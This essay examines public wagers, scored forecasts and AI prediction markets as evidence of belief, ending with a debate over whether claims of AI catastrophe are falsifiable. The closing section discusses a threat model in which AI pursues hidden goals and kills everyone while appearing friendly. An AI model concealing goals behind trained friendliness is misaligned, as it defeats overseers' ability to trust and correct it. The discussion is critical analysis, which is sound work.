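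Finally, negotiating a bet can show whether two people expect different things. In 2005 the climate modeller James Annan tried to bet with Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had been reported as willing to bet that global temperatures would fall over the next 20 years. By Annan's account, Lindzen wanted to stake $200 to win $10,000, a bet that would appeal to anyone who thought the chance of cooling was even slightly above 200/10,200, or about 2%. RealClimate's *Don't climate bet against the house* (2021) concluded that these odds placed Lindzen well inside the scientific mainstream. That goes a little too far, because a person who asks for favourable odds may think the outcome more likely than those odds imply, but Lindzen had declined to bet on cooling at anything close to even odds.

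A scored forecast can also supply precise terms, a record and a comparison of expectations, but a bet adds money and an opponent.

### Caplan's winning streak

Caplan publishes his bets and their results. The list in Caplan (2016) begins in 2007, when he staked $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next US president. Most of his later bets have been at even odds. He reported on Econlib that he had won all of the first 20 bets to come due, and Gelman later put his record at 23 out of 23. Caplan concedes that one win could be luck, but he thinks a long run of wins almost certainly shows superior knowledge and judgement.

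Caplan picks his opponents, so his chance of winning 23 bets in a row was better than the roughly 1 in 8 million it would have been if each bet were a coin toss. Another writer on Econlib looked through the first 20 and would have expected him to win about 16, because he had taken the more rational side. At that 80% rate, he would win all 20 only about 1% of the time. With a 90% chance on each bet, he would win 23 in a row about 9% of the time. The most likely explanation is that Caplan keeps finding people who will offer him even money on things at least 90% likely to go his way. Gelman credits him with "good judgment on what pitches to swing at", which is a real skill but different from being right about hard questions. The list also doesn't show how many bets he turned down.

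Caplan denies that he simply follows the consensus. In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, he calls consensus views on interesting questions "innumerate and paranoid".

Some bets were poor tests of the dispute behind them. In 2008 Caplan bet the commentator Mark Steyn $100 that no large member state would officially leave the European Union before 1 January 2020. Britain left on 31 January 2020, so Caplan won by a month. Readers of Caplan's blog Bet On It pointed out that the original argument was about whether the EU was close to collapse. Caplan would have lost if Britain had left five weeks earlier, even though the EU would have been no closer to collapse.

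Caplan also beat the economist Robert Murphy, who had predicted 10% inflation after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Was Murphy Foolish to Take Caplan's Bet?*, Geloso (2016) thinks the prediction was wrong but defensible, because central banks were greatly expanding the money supply. Murphy's forecast assumed both that the money supply would grow and that this growth would raise prices. The outcome of the bet showed that at least one of these assumptions was wrong, but not which one.

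The odds also affect how much a loss reflects on the loser. Cowen lost a bet with Caplan about whether US unemployment would fall below 5%, and then complained that the end of a bet becomes about the two people's relative status. On the page where Caplan (2016) discussed this, a reader noted that Cowen had needed only a chance above 9% to justify the bet. Cowen could therefore have expected to lose nine times in ten and still have had good reason to bet, so his loss is little evidence that he judged badly.

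### Seven wagers

The wagers below had more public attention than most of Caplan's, and each grew out of a larger argument.

| Wager | What the terms asked | Stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Ehrlich, 1980–1990 | Would the real price of five metals rise? | The change in value of a $1,000 basket | Simon won |
| Tierney and Simmons, 2005–2010 | Would oil average at least $200 a barrel in 2010, in 2005 dollars? | $5,000 a side | Tierney won |
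| Annan and two Russian physicists, 2005–2017 | Would 2012–2017 be warmer than 1998–2003? | $10,000 a side | Annan won |
| Koch and Chalmers, 1998–2023 | Would scientists find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain? | A case of wine | Chalmers won |
| Rootclaim and Miller, 2023–2024 | Would two judges favour a laboratory or a natural origin of Covid? | $100,000 a side | Miller won |
| Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002–2029 | Will a computer pass a specified Turing test? | $20,000 in total, for charity | Open |
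| Atwood and Carmack, 2022–2030 | Will fully autonomous cars be commercially available in major cities? | $10,000, for charity | Open |

### Metals and oil

Ehrlich argued in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that a growing population would outrun the world's resources. Simon thought people would respond to shortages by finding new supplies and substitutes. He let Ehrlich choose the materials, and Ehrlich and his colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper they bought $200 worth of each in September 1980. If the basket's inflation-adjusted value rose over ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich's side would. Ehrlich's side could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

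The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07, which means the basket had lost about 58% of its real value. He later wrote that he and his fellow scientists had always considered renewable resources a more important indicator of the planet's state, but had accepted the bet anyway.

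Simon may have been lucky in his decade. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) simulated the bet with the same five metals for every starting year from 1900 to 1997. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 ten-year bets, with an average return of 10.5%. He would also have won 59.0% of 83 bets lasting 25 years. The decade from 1980 was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich. Kiel and colleagues conclude that the result is not an argument against conservation, since business cycles, cartels and speculation also affect metal prices.

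Kiel and colleagues' 98 bets overlap, so they are much weaker evidence than 98 independent bets would be. A bet starting in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one starting in 1951, so the data hold little more information than ten separate decades. In a 2005 article that Kiel and colleagues cite, McClintick and Emmett found that Simon would have won in five of the century's ten decades, and would also have won a single bet covering the whole century. The result also depends on the final year. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the original bet had run until 2011.

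Suppose that metal prices had an 80% chance of rising over the decade under Ehrlich's theory and a 40% chance under Simon's. A fall would then favour Simon's theory by 3 to 1 (0.60/0.20), which is useful evidence but far from proof that scarcity will never matter. Ehrlich lost on the stated terms, and his theory of metal prices did badly in the decade he had chosen, but the wider dispute about population continued.

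In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second set of bets, $1,000 on each of 15 trends, including higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide, and less cropland and firewood per person. Simon refused them all. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* gives his reason as an analogy in which he would bet that the athletes at the next Olympics would perform better, but his opponents wanted to bet on things like the condition of the track. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, who checked the 15 trends in 2021, found that Simon would have lost 11 of the bets. His refusal was still consistent with his theory. Cropland per person can shrink because farmers grow more on each acre, and people may need less firewood because they have gas. Simon and Ehrlich agreed about several of the trends, and betting on them could not settle their disagreement about whether the trends made people worse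 off.

John Tierney, a New York Times columnist who admired Simon, made a similar bet about oil. Matthew Simmons, an investment banker, had argued in *Twilight in the Desert* (2005) that Saudi Arabia's oilfields were near their peak and could not supply the growth the world expected. Oil then cost about $65 a barrel, and Simmons expected it to average at least $200 in 2010, after adjusting for inflation. Tierney bet that it would average less, and shared the stake with Simon's widow, Rita.

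The price of oil reached about $145 in 2008 and then collapsed. Tierney reported at the end of 2010 that the year's average was just under $80, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons, who lost the bet, had died that August, but his colleagues checked the figures and paid.

The $71 price showed that Simmons's number was wrong, but it didn't refute the idea that oil was becoming scarcer, because the price had still risen faster than inflation. The economist Zagros Madjd-Sadjadi lost a bet on cheaper oil during the same decade. In 2000, with oil at about $30, he bet forestry professor David South that the inflation-adjusted price would fall to $25 by 2010. He paid South $1,242 in January 2010, when oil cost $81. Saudi output is a more direct test of Simmons's theory than either bet, and it was higher in the mid-2010s than when he wrote his book.

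### Global temperature

Annan suspected that many people who publicly predicted global cooling did not believe it. After failing to agree terms with seven sceptics, he found two takers in 2005: Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, solar physicists in Irkutsk, Russia. They held that the Sun's activity drives the Earth's temperature and that a quieter Sun would soon cool the planet. Climate Crocks' *Climate Deniers Lose 10k Bet on Global Cooling* (2018) reprints the terms from *Nature*. The two sides would compare the average global surface temperature in 1998–2003 with that in 2012–2017, using US National Climatic Data Center records.

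The earlier period included the exceptionally hot year of 1998, which helped the Russians, but Annan still won easily. By his account, 1998 was less than 0.01°C warmer than 2012, and every year after 2012 was warmer than both.

The physicists didn't pay. Slashdot's *Climate Modeller Wins $10,000 Wager Against Solar Physicists, Fails To Collect* (2018) quotes Annan as saying that Bashkirtsev refused and Mashnich would not answer his emails. Bashkirtsev instead proposed a new bet, for $100,000 over another eight years. Annan declined because he didn't expect to see that money either, according to Waldman's *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost* (2018). RealClimate reported that the debt was still unpaid in February 2021.

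In Layzej's *climate modeller wins $10,000 wager against Solar physicists*, a reader summarizes a Russian newspaper article about Bashkirtsev's reasons. Bashkirtsev reportedly admitted that he had lost, but said that warming was slowing down and that it would make more sense to settle in 2025. This is the "off on timing" defence from Tetlock's list, although Bashkirtsev had agreed to the original date.

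Annan's bet with the physicists came closer to settling the underlying dispute than the bet on metals did, because the two theories predicted opposite changes in what the bettors measured. If the physicists gave cooling an 80% chance and Annan gave it 5%, the warming favoured his view by nearly 5 to 1 (0.95/0.20). The warming counts heavily against their theory of solar cooling, though comparing two averages can't by itself show what caused it.

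Annan had foreseen that payment might be a problem. He wrote on his blog that "settlement risk was the biggest uncertainty right from the start", but he had hoped that the physicists would value their reputations more than the money. Other winners of climate bets had mixed success in collecting. Hugh Ellsaesser lost $100 to the climate scientist James Hansen over whether a new temperature record would come within three years of 1989, and paid promptly. The blogger Pierre Gosselin paid after betting that the 2010s would be cooler than the previous decade, but many of the readers who had joined him did not. Payment could also be slow on the other side of the climate debate. As of 2021, nobody had paid out on a bet in which Joe Romm, a writer who warned of rapid warming, had predicted a faster loss of Arctic summer ice than occurred.

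RealClimate concludes that a bet can't separate sincere claims from insincere ones unless a third party holds the stakes in escrow. Someone who never means to pay risks only embarrassment, which bothers some people less than the organizers of these bets had expected.

Annan also lost a bet that he was right to make. In 2007 the BBC programme *More or Less* arranged a £100 wager between him and David Whitehouse, who doubted that warming was continuing. Annan bet that the British temperature series HadCRUT would show a new annual record by 2011. According to Skeptical Science, he calculated the chance at 87.5%. No record appeared, and he lost. A few months later the series' compilers published a revised version with better coverage of the Arctic, in which 2010 was warmer than 1998. The planet had kept warming, but the bet depended on what one data series showed at one date.

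### Consciousness and the origin of Covid

Price indexes and thermometers decided the bets so far. When no agreed measure exists, the result depends on somebody's judgement.

In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness, meaning a specific pattern of brain activity that accompanies conscious experience. The bet was forgotten until a Swedish journalist reminded them of it two decades later. They settled it on stage in New York in June 2023, at an event where researchers presented an adversarial collaboration that tested two leading theories of how the brain produces consciousness. Some of each theory's predictions held and others failed.

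Koch graciously conceded and handed over the wine. He could have disputed the loss, because "clear" had no definition and there were several promising candidates. The bet showed that experts had not agreed on a signature by 2023. It did not address the deeper question for which Chalmers is famous, of why brain activity should come with any experience at all. Koch then offered the same bet for another 25 years, and Chalmers accepted, which suggests that Koch still expected a signature to be found, but later than he had first predicted.

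Rootclaim, an Israeli company that estimates the probability of disputed events, offered to debate anyone for $100,000 on its conclusion that the Covid pandemic most likely began with a laboratory leak. Peter Miller accepted and argued that the virus had passed from animals to people. The two sides agreed on two judges with scientific training, who read written submissions and watched about 15 hours of debate. In February 2024, both judges decided for Miller.

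Rootclaim still thought a laboratory leak was the more likely explanation. It said that the judges had made mistakes in weighing the probabilities and that the format favoured whoever could recall more facts. Some of these complaints may be fair, but the company had helped to choose both the judges and the format. Even so, the large stake gave each side a strong reason to find the weak points in the other's case, and the debate left a long record that anyone can check.

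Two judges decided the bet because no decisive evidence was available, and their verdict didn't end the dispute. In January 2025 the US Central Intelligence Agency said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. That June, a World Health Organization expert group found that the available evidence leaned towards an animal origin but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak. If conclusive evidence ever appears, it could show that the winner of the bet was wrong.

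### Long Bets and wagers on technology

The Long Now Foundation started the website Long Bets in 2002 for public wagers lasting at least two years. Both sides pay their stakes at the start, and all the money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Paying upfront removes the risk that Annan ran, because nobody has to collect from a loser. Giving the money to charity weakens Tabarrok's tax, because losers have only given to a cause they didn't pick.

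In the site's best-known decided bet, Warren Buffett wagered that a low-cost fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large American companies would beat a selection of hedge funds over the ten years from 2008. The index fund returned about 7% a year, against about 2% for the hedge funds. Ted Seides, who had chosen the hedge funds, conceded in 2017, before the bet ended. He added that American shares had done unusually well and that he thought he would have a good chance of winning over the following decade. The result showed that those funds did badly in that period. It was only one test of Buffett's general advice about fees, but the gap was large enough to make it fairly informative.

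The first wager on the site concerns machine intelligence. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took the other side. In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden computer and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Turing left most of the details open, so Kapor and Kurzweil wrote their own rules:

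- Three human judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text.
- Each interview lasts two hours, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 in all.
- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or exceed those of at least two of the three people.

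Under the ranking rule, even a perfect imitation could fail a single session by bad luck. If the judges could not tell the computer from the people, it would be equally likely to take any of the four places, so it would finish in the top two only half the time, or somewhat more often once ties are counted. The computer could also fail by showing superhuman speed or knowledge, so it would have to hide them.

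The wager was still open in October 2026, and apparently nobody had yet held the full test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that in shorter tests, with five-minute conversations, people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona. A two-hour test with a determined judge is much harder, because the judge can return to earlier answers and look for contradictions. In early 2025 a prediction-market page, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, listed a 63% chance that an AI would pass the Long Bets version by the end of 2029.

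The careful rules should produce a clear winner, but the result may not settle whether a computer can match human intelligence without a human body and life, which is what Kapor and Kurzweil disagreed about. Kapor's supporters can say that a computer that passes is only good at imitating people, and if none passes by the deadline, Kurzweil's supporters can say that nobody tried to build a machine that pretends to be human.

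A 2022 bet between Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' website Stack Overflow, and the games programmer John Carmack shows how much one technical term can matter in a wager. Carmack bet that cars with "Level 5" autonomy would be commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030, and Atwood bet that they would not. Level 5, the top of an engineering scale, means that a car can drive itself anywhere a competent person could. Level 4 cars drive themselves only in certain areas or conditions.

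Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, already sells rides in driverless cars in several American cities. Those cars are Level 4, so they don't meet the terms. Atwood could therefore win in 2030 even if most people in large cities travel by driverless taxi, though many listeners would count that as a victory for Carmack. A second bet on the number of paid driverless trips would test whether the technology is useful separately from whether it can drive everywhere.

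## The case that wagers reveal little

Hanson, Tabarrok and Caplan treat a bet as good evidence of what someone believes, and a long run of wins as evidence of good judgement. Critics such as the economists Noah Smith and Tyler Cowen reply that people bet, or refuse to bet, for many reasons besides belief. Someone who loses a bet can also go on believing the theory behind it.

### What the odds hide

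Someone who accepts a bet shows only which side of the odds their probability lies on. This came up on an online forum where Vasco Grilo and David Manheim had agreed a bet on US unemployment. Manheim wrote that the terms were close to fair by his estimate, and that he was betting mostly to put his unusually pessimistic views on record. One commenter would have preferred a bet that each man expected to be very profitable for himself. Another noted that Grilo was willing to give 2 to 1 for 2029, and thought Manheim should have got 3 to 1 or better.

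Suppose a pessimist gives a recession a 35% chance and an optimist gives it 5%. They bet at 2 to 1, which implies a 33% chance. The pessimist stakes $1 to win $2 and expects to gain 5 cents on average, while the optimist expects to gain 85 cents. At 4 to 1, which implies a 20% chance, each would expect to gain 75 cents with the same stake. If onlookers know that the two set the odds at the midpoint of their estimates, they can infer that the midpoint is 20%. They can't tell from the 2 to 1 bet whether the optimist believes 5% or 30%.

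Midpoint odds still don't show the size of the disagreement, because 21% and 19% also average 20%. The simplest remedy is for both people to publish their probabilities alongside the bet. Manheim partly did this by commenting that his own figure was near the one the odds implied.

A series of offers can also narrow the range. A person who accepts 2 to 1 but refuses even money seems to put the probability between 33% and 50%. The forum LessWrong advises people either to accept a proposed bet or to change their beliefs until the bet no longer looks profitable. Both methods assume that only the probability affects the decision to bet.

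### Hedges, small stakes and publicity

In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, Smith (2013) agreed that economists often sound more certain than they should. He objected to judging a bet separately from everything else a person owns, because the person may have made the bet to offset another risk.

His example, which *Betting odds* (2015) works through, involves two bets on inflation. The economist Brad DeLong gives Smith odds of 50 to 1 that inflation will not exceed 5%. Smith then gives Patrick Chovanec 25 to 1 on the same question, this time taking DeLong's side. If each stake is $100, the results are:

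| | Bet with DeLong | Bet with Chovanec | Smith's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation exceeds 5% | +$5,000 | −$2,500 | +$2,500 |
| Inflation stays at or below 5% | −$100 | +$100 | $0 |

Smith cannot lose, whatever he believes about inflation. If Chovanec staked $150 instead, Smith would make $1,250 if inflation was high and $50 if it wasn't. But someone who saw only the bet with DeLong would conclude that Smith put the chance of high inflation above about 2%. In Equitable Growth's *Is U.S. at Immediate Risk of Becoming “Argentina”?* (2014), DeLong called Smith's side of their bet irrational and thought he should have demanded odds about ten times longer. That criticism fails if Smith could pass the risk on at 25 to 1.

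People can also use bets to hedge against disappointments that aren't financial. Readers who discussed Smith's post on LessWrong gave the example of Stephen Hawking, who bet against the existence of black holes after years of studying them. If black holes existed, he would be too pleased to mind losing, and if they didn't, he would at least win the bet. Similarly, an investor with most of her savings in AI companies could bet against rapid AI progress without expecting to win.

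Caplan answers in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that few people think this way. Nobody can work out a stranger's views on economic policy from his investments, and investments rarely change when beliefs do. Caplan says Cowen changes his mind a hundred times a day but has followed the same simple financial strategy for years. Most people keep separate mental accounts, so someone who bets on inflation is thinking about inflation, not about balancing a portfolio.

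This seems right for a $100 bet between professors. But Caplan concedes that the standard theory works tolerably well for sophisticated investors, and that exception covers many of the people who make the boldest claims about AI. The head of an AI company has a fortune, a job and a reputation that depend on the technology. In *Some points on betting*, Eli Dourado reported that everyone in the 2013 debate accepted two of the critics' points: a bet may not reflect the bettor's belief if it is a hedge, and people cannot trade much of what they have at risk.

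Risk aversion distorts large bets most. Suppose a bettor has $1,000, and halving her wealth would hurt her as much as doubling it would help. She would need to be at least 63% confident to stake $500 at even odds, but only slightly more than 50% confident to stake $10. Small stakes therefore nearly remove the distortion, but they also make the money matter less to the bettor than the attention the bet attracts.

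A reader of Econlib (2010) argued against Caplan that an academic's reputation is worth far more than half a day's pay, so a $100 bet should hardly make anyone more confident of the academic's sincerity than a $1 bet would. It might even make them less confident, because a person who was sure could bet more or offer better odds. The objection shows that the money in a small bet adds little evidence of sincerity. But a dated public prediction still exposes the speaker to embarrassment, which may be the larger part of the stake.

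### Who bets and who refuses

When someone asked why supporters of betting didn't bet more, Caplan replied that "getting wrong people to bet is like pulling teeth" (Econlib 2013). If he is right, settled bets leave out many people who were wrong. They also leave out people who were right but don't bet. A list of bets on AI is therefore a poor guide to how well AI optimists or pessimists predict in general. It mostly covers people who have spare money, like arguing in public and have found someone willing to bet against them.

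Caplan thinks refusing to bet is informative too. In *Bets beat the market epistemically*, he writes that people who refuse to bet at all know, deep down, that they don't know what they're talking about. Another Econlib writer compares this argument to boys who dare a friend to pull a girl's ponytail and call him afraid when he won't, though he may simply be kind.

People have many ordinary reasons to refuse a bet. Simon turned down Ehrlich's second set of bets because he disagreed about what the trends meant, and Annan's unpaid winnings are a good reason to avoid betting with strangers. A stake that an investor would hardly notice might be a student's rent. Some people think gambling is wrong. Employees of AI companies may know a great deal about the next model but have a duty not to trade on that knowledge.

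Offering an alternative to the bet can test these explanations. Someone who objects to the terms can propose better ones, someone who can't afford $1,000 can stake $1, and someone who objects to gambling can publish a probability without staking anything. Refusing all of these while still speaking with great certainty is much better evidence of bluffing than turning down one bet. Caplan's claim is strongest in that case, since he was writing about people who refuse every bet.

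### What Murphy did after losing

Robert Murphy's bets on inflation show the limits of what a public loss can change. Murphy belongs to the Austrian school of economics, which blames booms and busts on central banks that make credit too cheap. In 2009 the Federal Reserve was creating money on a huge scale, and he expected inflation of more than 20%. He made his $100 bet with Caplan, which ran until January 2016, and then a larger one with the economist David Henderson. Under the second bet, Henderson would pay Murphy $500 if US consumer prices rose by at least 10% over any 12-month period before January 2013, and otherwise Murphy would pay Henderson (Econlib, 2012).

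One reader noticed that the bet slightly favoured Henderson, which Murphy knew when he signed. If Murphy won, he would receive dollars that had lost value. After 10% inflation, $500 would buy what about $455 had bought a year earlier, so Murphy needed roughly a 52% chance of winning to break even.

Annual inflation peaked at almost 4%. In *Murphy Inflation Smackdown* (2012), Murphy admitted "I screwed up", then described a defence that Austrians could use. They could argue that the Federal Reserve had raised prices, but that without its action prices would have fallen further than he had expected. On this account, his model of the economy was right and only his starting point was wrong. He pointed out that Keynesian economists had defended Christina Romer, an adviser to President Obama, in the same way when unemployment went above her forecast. DeLong accepted part of this, and estimated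 that prices would have been about 10% lower if the Federal Reserve had not acted.

Two days later, in *Learning From Brad DeLong and Paul Krugman* (2013), Murphy wrote that he was "not sure yet" what had gone wrong. He suggested that a bubble in dollars and government bonds might be taking longer to burst than he had thought. This is the "off on timing" defence from Tetlock's list. Murphy named one observation that would count against him, the Federal Reserve shrinking its holdings without serious trouble, but he gave no date for it. Even the inflation that followed the Covid pandemic peaked at about 9% in 2022, below the 10% he had needed.

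Murphy's critics also claimed too much. DeLong wanted him to announce that he had been wrong about everything and close his blog for five years. DeLong and Paul Krugman, another prominent Keynesian, treated the result as a defeat for people who wanted to cut government spending, even though Henderson, who won the bet, wanted to cut it too. Steve Horwitz, an Austrian economist, wrote that he could hold the same basic theory as Murphy and still take Henderson's side if he expected banks to hold on to the new money. The loss was evidence that Murphy had misjudged how much money people and banks would want to hold, and much weaker evidence about Austrian theory.

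Murphy did change his mind about some things. He stopped writing much about inflation, and began radio interviews on the subject by admitting that his prediction hadn't come true. He wrote that inflation "wasn't the clear and present danger" he had thought, and that abolishing the federal tax agency was now more urgent than abolishing the Federal Reserve. But he kept his theory of recessions, and in a later account of a symposium in the magazine Reason, he said his objection to the Federal Reserve's policies had never depended on the forecast.

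A bet rules out some of the explanations a loser could otherwise give, which is the best reply to the objection that losers explain away their losses. Peter Schiff, an analyst who had also warned of inflation, said in Reason's *Whatever Happened to Inflation?* that high inflation was easy to see for anyone who made "a genuine attempt to measure it". Murphy could hardly say this, because he had accepted the official index for his bet in 2009 despite doubting it.

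Murphy paid Caplan in January 2016. Prices had risen by only 9.5% in almost six years, less than Murphy had needed in a single year. In *I Win My Inflation Bet with Robert Murphy*, Caplan said he had been eager to bet because the market for inflation-protected government bonds consistently forecast low inflation. His win therefore supports trusting that market over Murphy's forecast, but it doesn't show that Caplan understood money better than other economists.

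### What AI prediction markets ask

A large prediction market avoids some of the problems of a bet between two people, because its price doesn't depend on one person's finances or vanity. But most trading on the big commercial markets is on subjects other than AI. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), an analysis by the head of FutureSearch, found that sports accounted for roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up more than 80% on Polymarket. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts, so its head has an interest in how prediction markets are judged, but the figures come from the sites' own trading.

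In many of the markets on AI, traders bet on which company or model will top a ranking on a certain date. The ranking is usually the text leaderboard of Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Asterisk doubts that these markets could help anyone choose a model or write a law. Some last only a week, and the votes measure what users prefer, not how well a model performs on tasks with known answers.

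The terms can also produce odd results. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), from a website that promotes betting apps, compares the monthly markets on Polymarket and Kalshi. Polymarket's bettors pick the company with the top model, while Kalshi's pick from a list of named models that leaves out some that could win.

| Month in 2026 | Winner on Polymarket | Amount traded | Winner on Kalshi | Amount traded |
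|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic | $8.2 million | No listed model | $1.7 million |
| August | Anthropic | $3.3 million | Claude Opus 5 (max) | $155,000 |
| September | Anthropic | $4.2 million | No listed model | $254,000 |
| October | Google | $4.2 million | No listed model | $97,000 |

In three of these four months, everyone who had bet on a listed Kalshi model lost. For the December markets, Kalshi checks the ranking at 10 a.m. and Polymarket at noon, so a change between those times could give the two sites different leaders. If its other tiebreakers fail, Polymarket picks the company that comes first alphabetically. These criteria are clear, but the bets they settle have little to do with how capable AI is.

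Other markets depend on what companies announce. Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* rules use the company that makes a model as the source for whether it has been released. In an article apparently from late 2025, The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI the following year at 11% to 15%. OpenAI itself decides whether to make that announcement. Traders also bet on AI companies as businesses. The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) reported that by late October 2026 they had traded $6 million on when Anthropic would list on the stock market, and could also bet on which bank would lead the listing.

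Asterisk looked for markets that test whether governments and executives keep their word. It found 184, with $173 million in trading. Two-thirds of that trading was on the files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and most of the rest concerned Donald Trump. Little of it concerned executives' promises about AI.

Better questions could make these markets more useful. When many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect of American strikes on Iran in June 2025, prediction markets gave a 58% chance of strikes that week, and bombers were already on their way. In Asterisk's data, markets that lasted at least 90 days were more accurate when they had more trading. The analysis found no significant relationship between trading and accuracy in shorter markets, which include the monthly AI markets. A year-long market on an independently measured AI capability would deserve more attention, if enough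 people traded on it.

### Employees with inside knowledge

AI markets also attract people who already know the answer. The Information described companies trying to stop their staff from betting with confidential information, at a time when wagers on a single new OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using such information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a spokesperson saying that company policy forbids using confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades.

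There may have been other cases. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 digital wallets as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company looked at signs such as account age and trading history. These signs justify an investigation but don't prove insider trading, because a lucky outsider with a new account could look the same.

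A criminal case against a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, followed in May. Allyn (2026), in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, reports that prosecutors accused him of using confidential data to bet on which people Google users had searched for most. Google put him on leave and said he had found the data with a tool available to every employee. His lawyers argue that he traded outside the United States. The case doesn't concern an AI model, but a model's release date could leak in much the same way.

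The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator, treats such trading as fraud if the trader breaches a duty to whoever supplied the information. The National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* counts four cases the commission has brought, none of them about AI markets, and warns that many employers' rules may not clearly cover these bets. The sites have rules as well. Polymarket's head of investigations told NPR in October 2026 that people must not trade on information they have a duty to protect. Traders on its international site can remain anonymous to the public, although she said her team had always been able to identify potential suspects. According to The Block's *'You're committing crime in broad daylight'* (2026), Kalshi's chief executive argued that open records of trades make offenders easier to catch.

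An insider's bet can make a market more accurate, and prediction sites had courted insiders for that reason, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Someone who only wants to know when a model will appear may benefit from such a bet. But a trader who has seen the release schedule has shown no skill at forecasting AI, and outsiders who suspect they are betting against employees have good reason not to bet. If employees obey rules against such bets, the price won't reflect some of the best information.

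### Single bets and long records

The odds people accept in a bet can differ from what they believe, but this gap largely disappears when forecasters state their probabilities. Risk aversion, hedging and a lack of money matter much less when nobody stakes anything. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, although a prize for first place can tempt forecasters to exaggerate their confidence and hope for luck. Bad luck is less likely to explain a poor score over many questions than to explain one lost bet.

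Self-selection affects scored forecasts too, because people can stay out of a tournament or skip the questions they find hardest. Inside information can improve a score as easily as it can win a bet. A forecaster with a bad record can still say that the questions didn't measure what matters, and sometimes she will be right. A hundred accurate forecasts of which model would lead Arena each month would be poor evidence about whether AI will cause mass unemployment.

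## Whether claims of AI catastrophe can be falsified

If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the people who predicted it. We can test such a prediction only by what it implies about the years before the catastrophe, and critics say it implies almost nothing about them.

Their main target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. The blogger SE Gyges, in *counting arguments and ai*, quotes the book's central claim that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The claim is conditional and has no deadline, so a decade without superintelligence would leave it untested.

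### The charge

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the fullest case against the book. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they would lose business if governments stopped AI development as the book recommends. That is a reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't make their argument wrong. The argument has five steps:

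1. Yudkowsky and Soares say that current training methods will give AIs preferences very different from ours, and that a powerful enough AI will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.
2. This is a claim about existing methods, so it should have consequences for the AIs that companies have already built with them.
3. The book's main chapter on the subject consists largely of parables, including about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, and cites almost no research on real AIs.
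4. Experience with real AIs points the other way. Millions of people use them every day, often in situations that their training didn't cover, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.
5. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this good behaviour, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly whatever their underlying goals. A theory that survives both good and bad behaviour explains events only after they happen.

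Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about the AI systems that would precede a hostile superintelligence, and call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They say it would be unreasonable to demand proof that such a superintelligence already exists. They compare the book's reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. This is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

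Barnett had made a similar complaint in 2024, in response to MIRI's communications strategy. He thought several people there put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while his own estimate was below 20%. He argued that anyone whose model of AI justified such confidence should be able to use it to make new predictions that others could check before any catastrophe.

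In *against doom and pause ai*, Gyges points to two developments that should have changed the minds of people who expect an AI catastrophe. Earlier warnings often described a computer in a basement improving itself until nobody could stop it, but modern AI needs huge amounts of computing power and electricity. Human values have also turned out to be fairly easy to convey to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A commenter replied that the standard scenario no longer involved a basement computer. Gyges's point still applies, because anyone whose worry rested partly on that scenario should now be somewhat less worried.

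Gyges also recommends *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom*, an essay by the blogger 1a3orn, for showing that having many arguments does not in itself make a case better. If critics can refute one argument after another without making a believer any less confident, the arguments are probably not the reason for the belief. A conclusion can legitimately rest on several independent arguments, but then refuting each one should lower confidence at least a little.

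### Six kinds of misbehaviour

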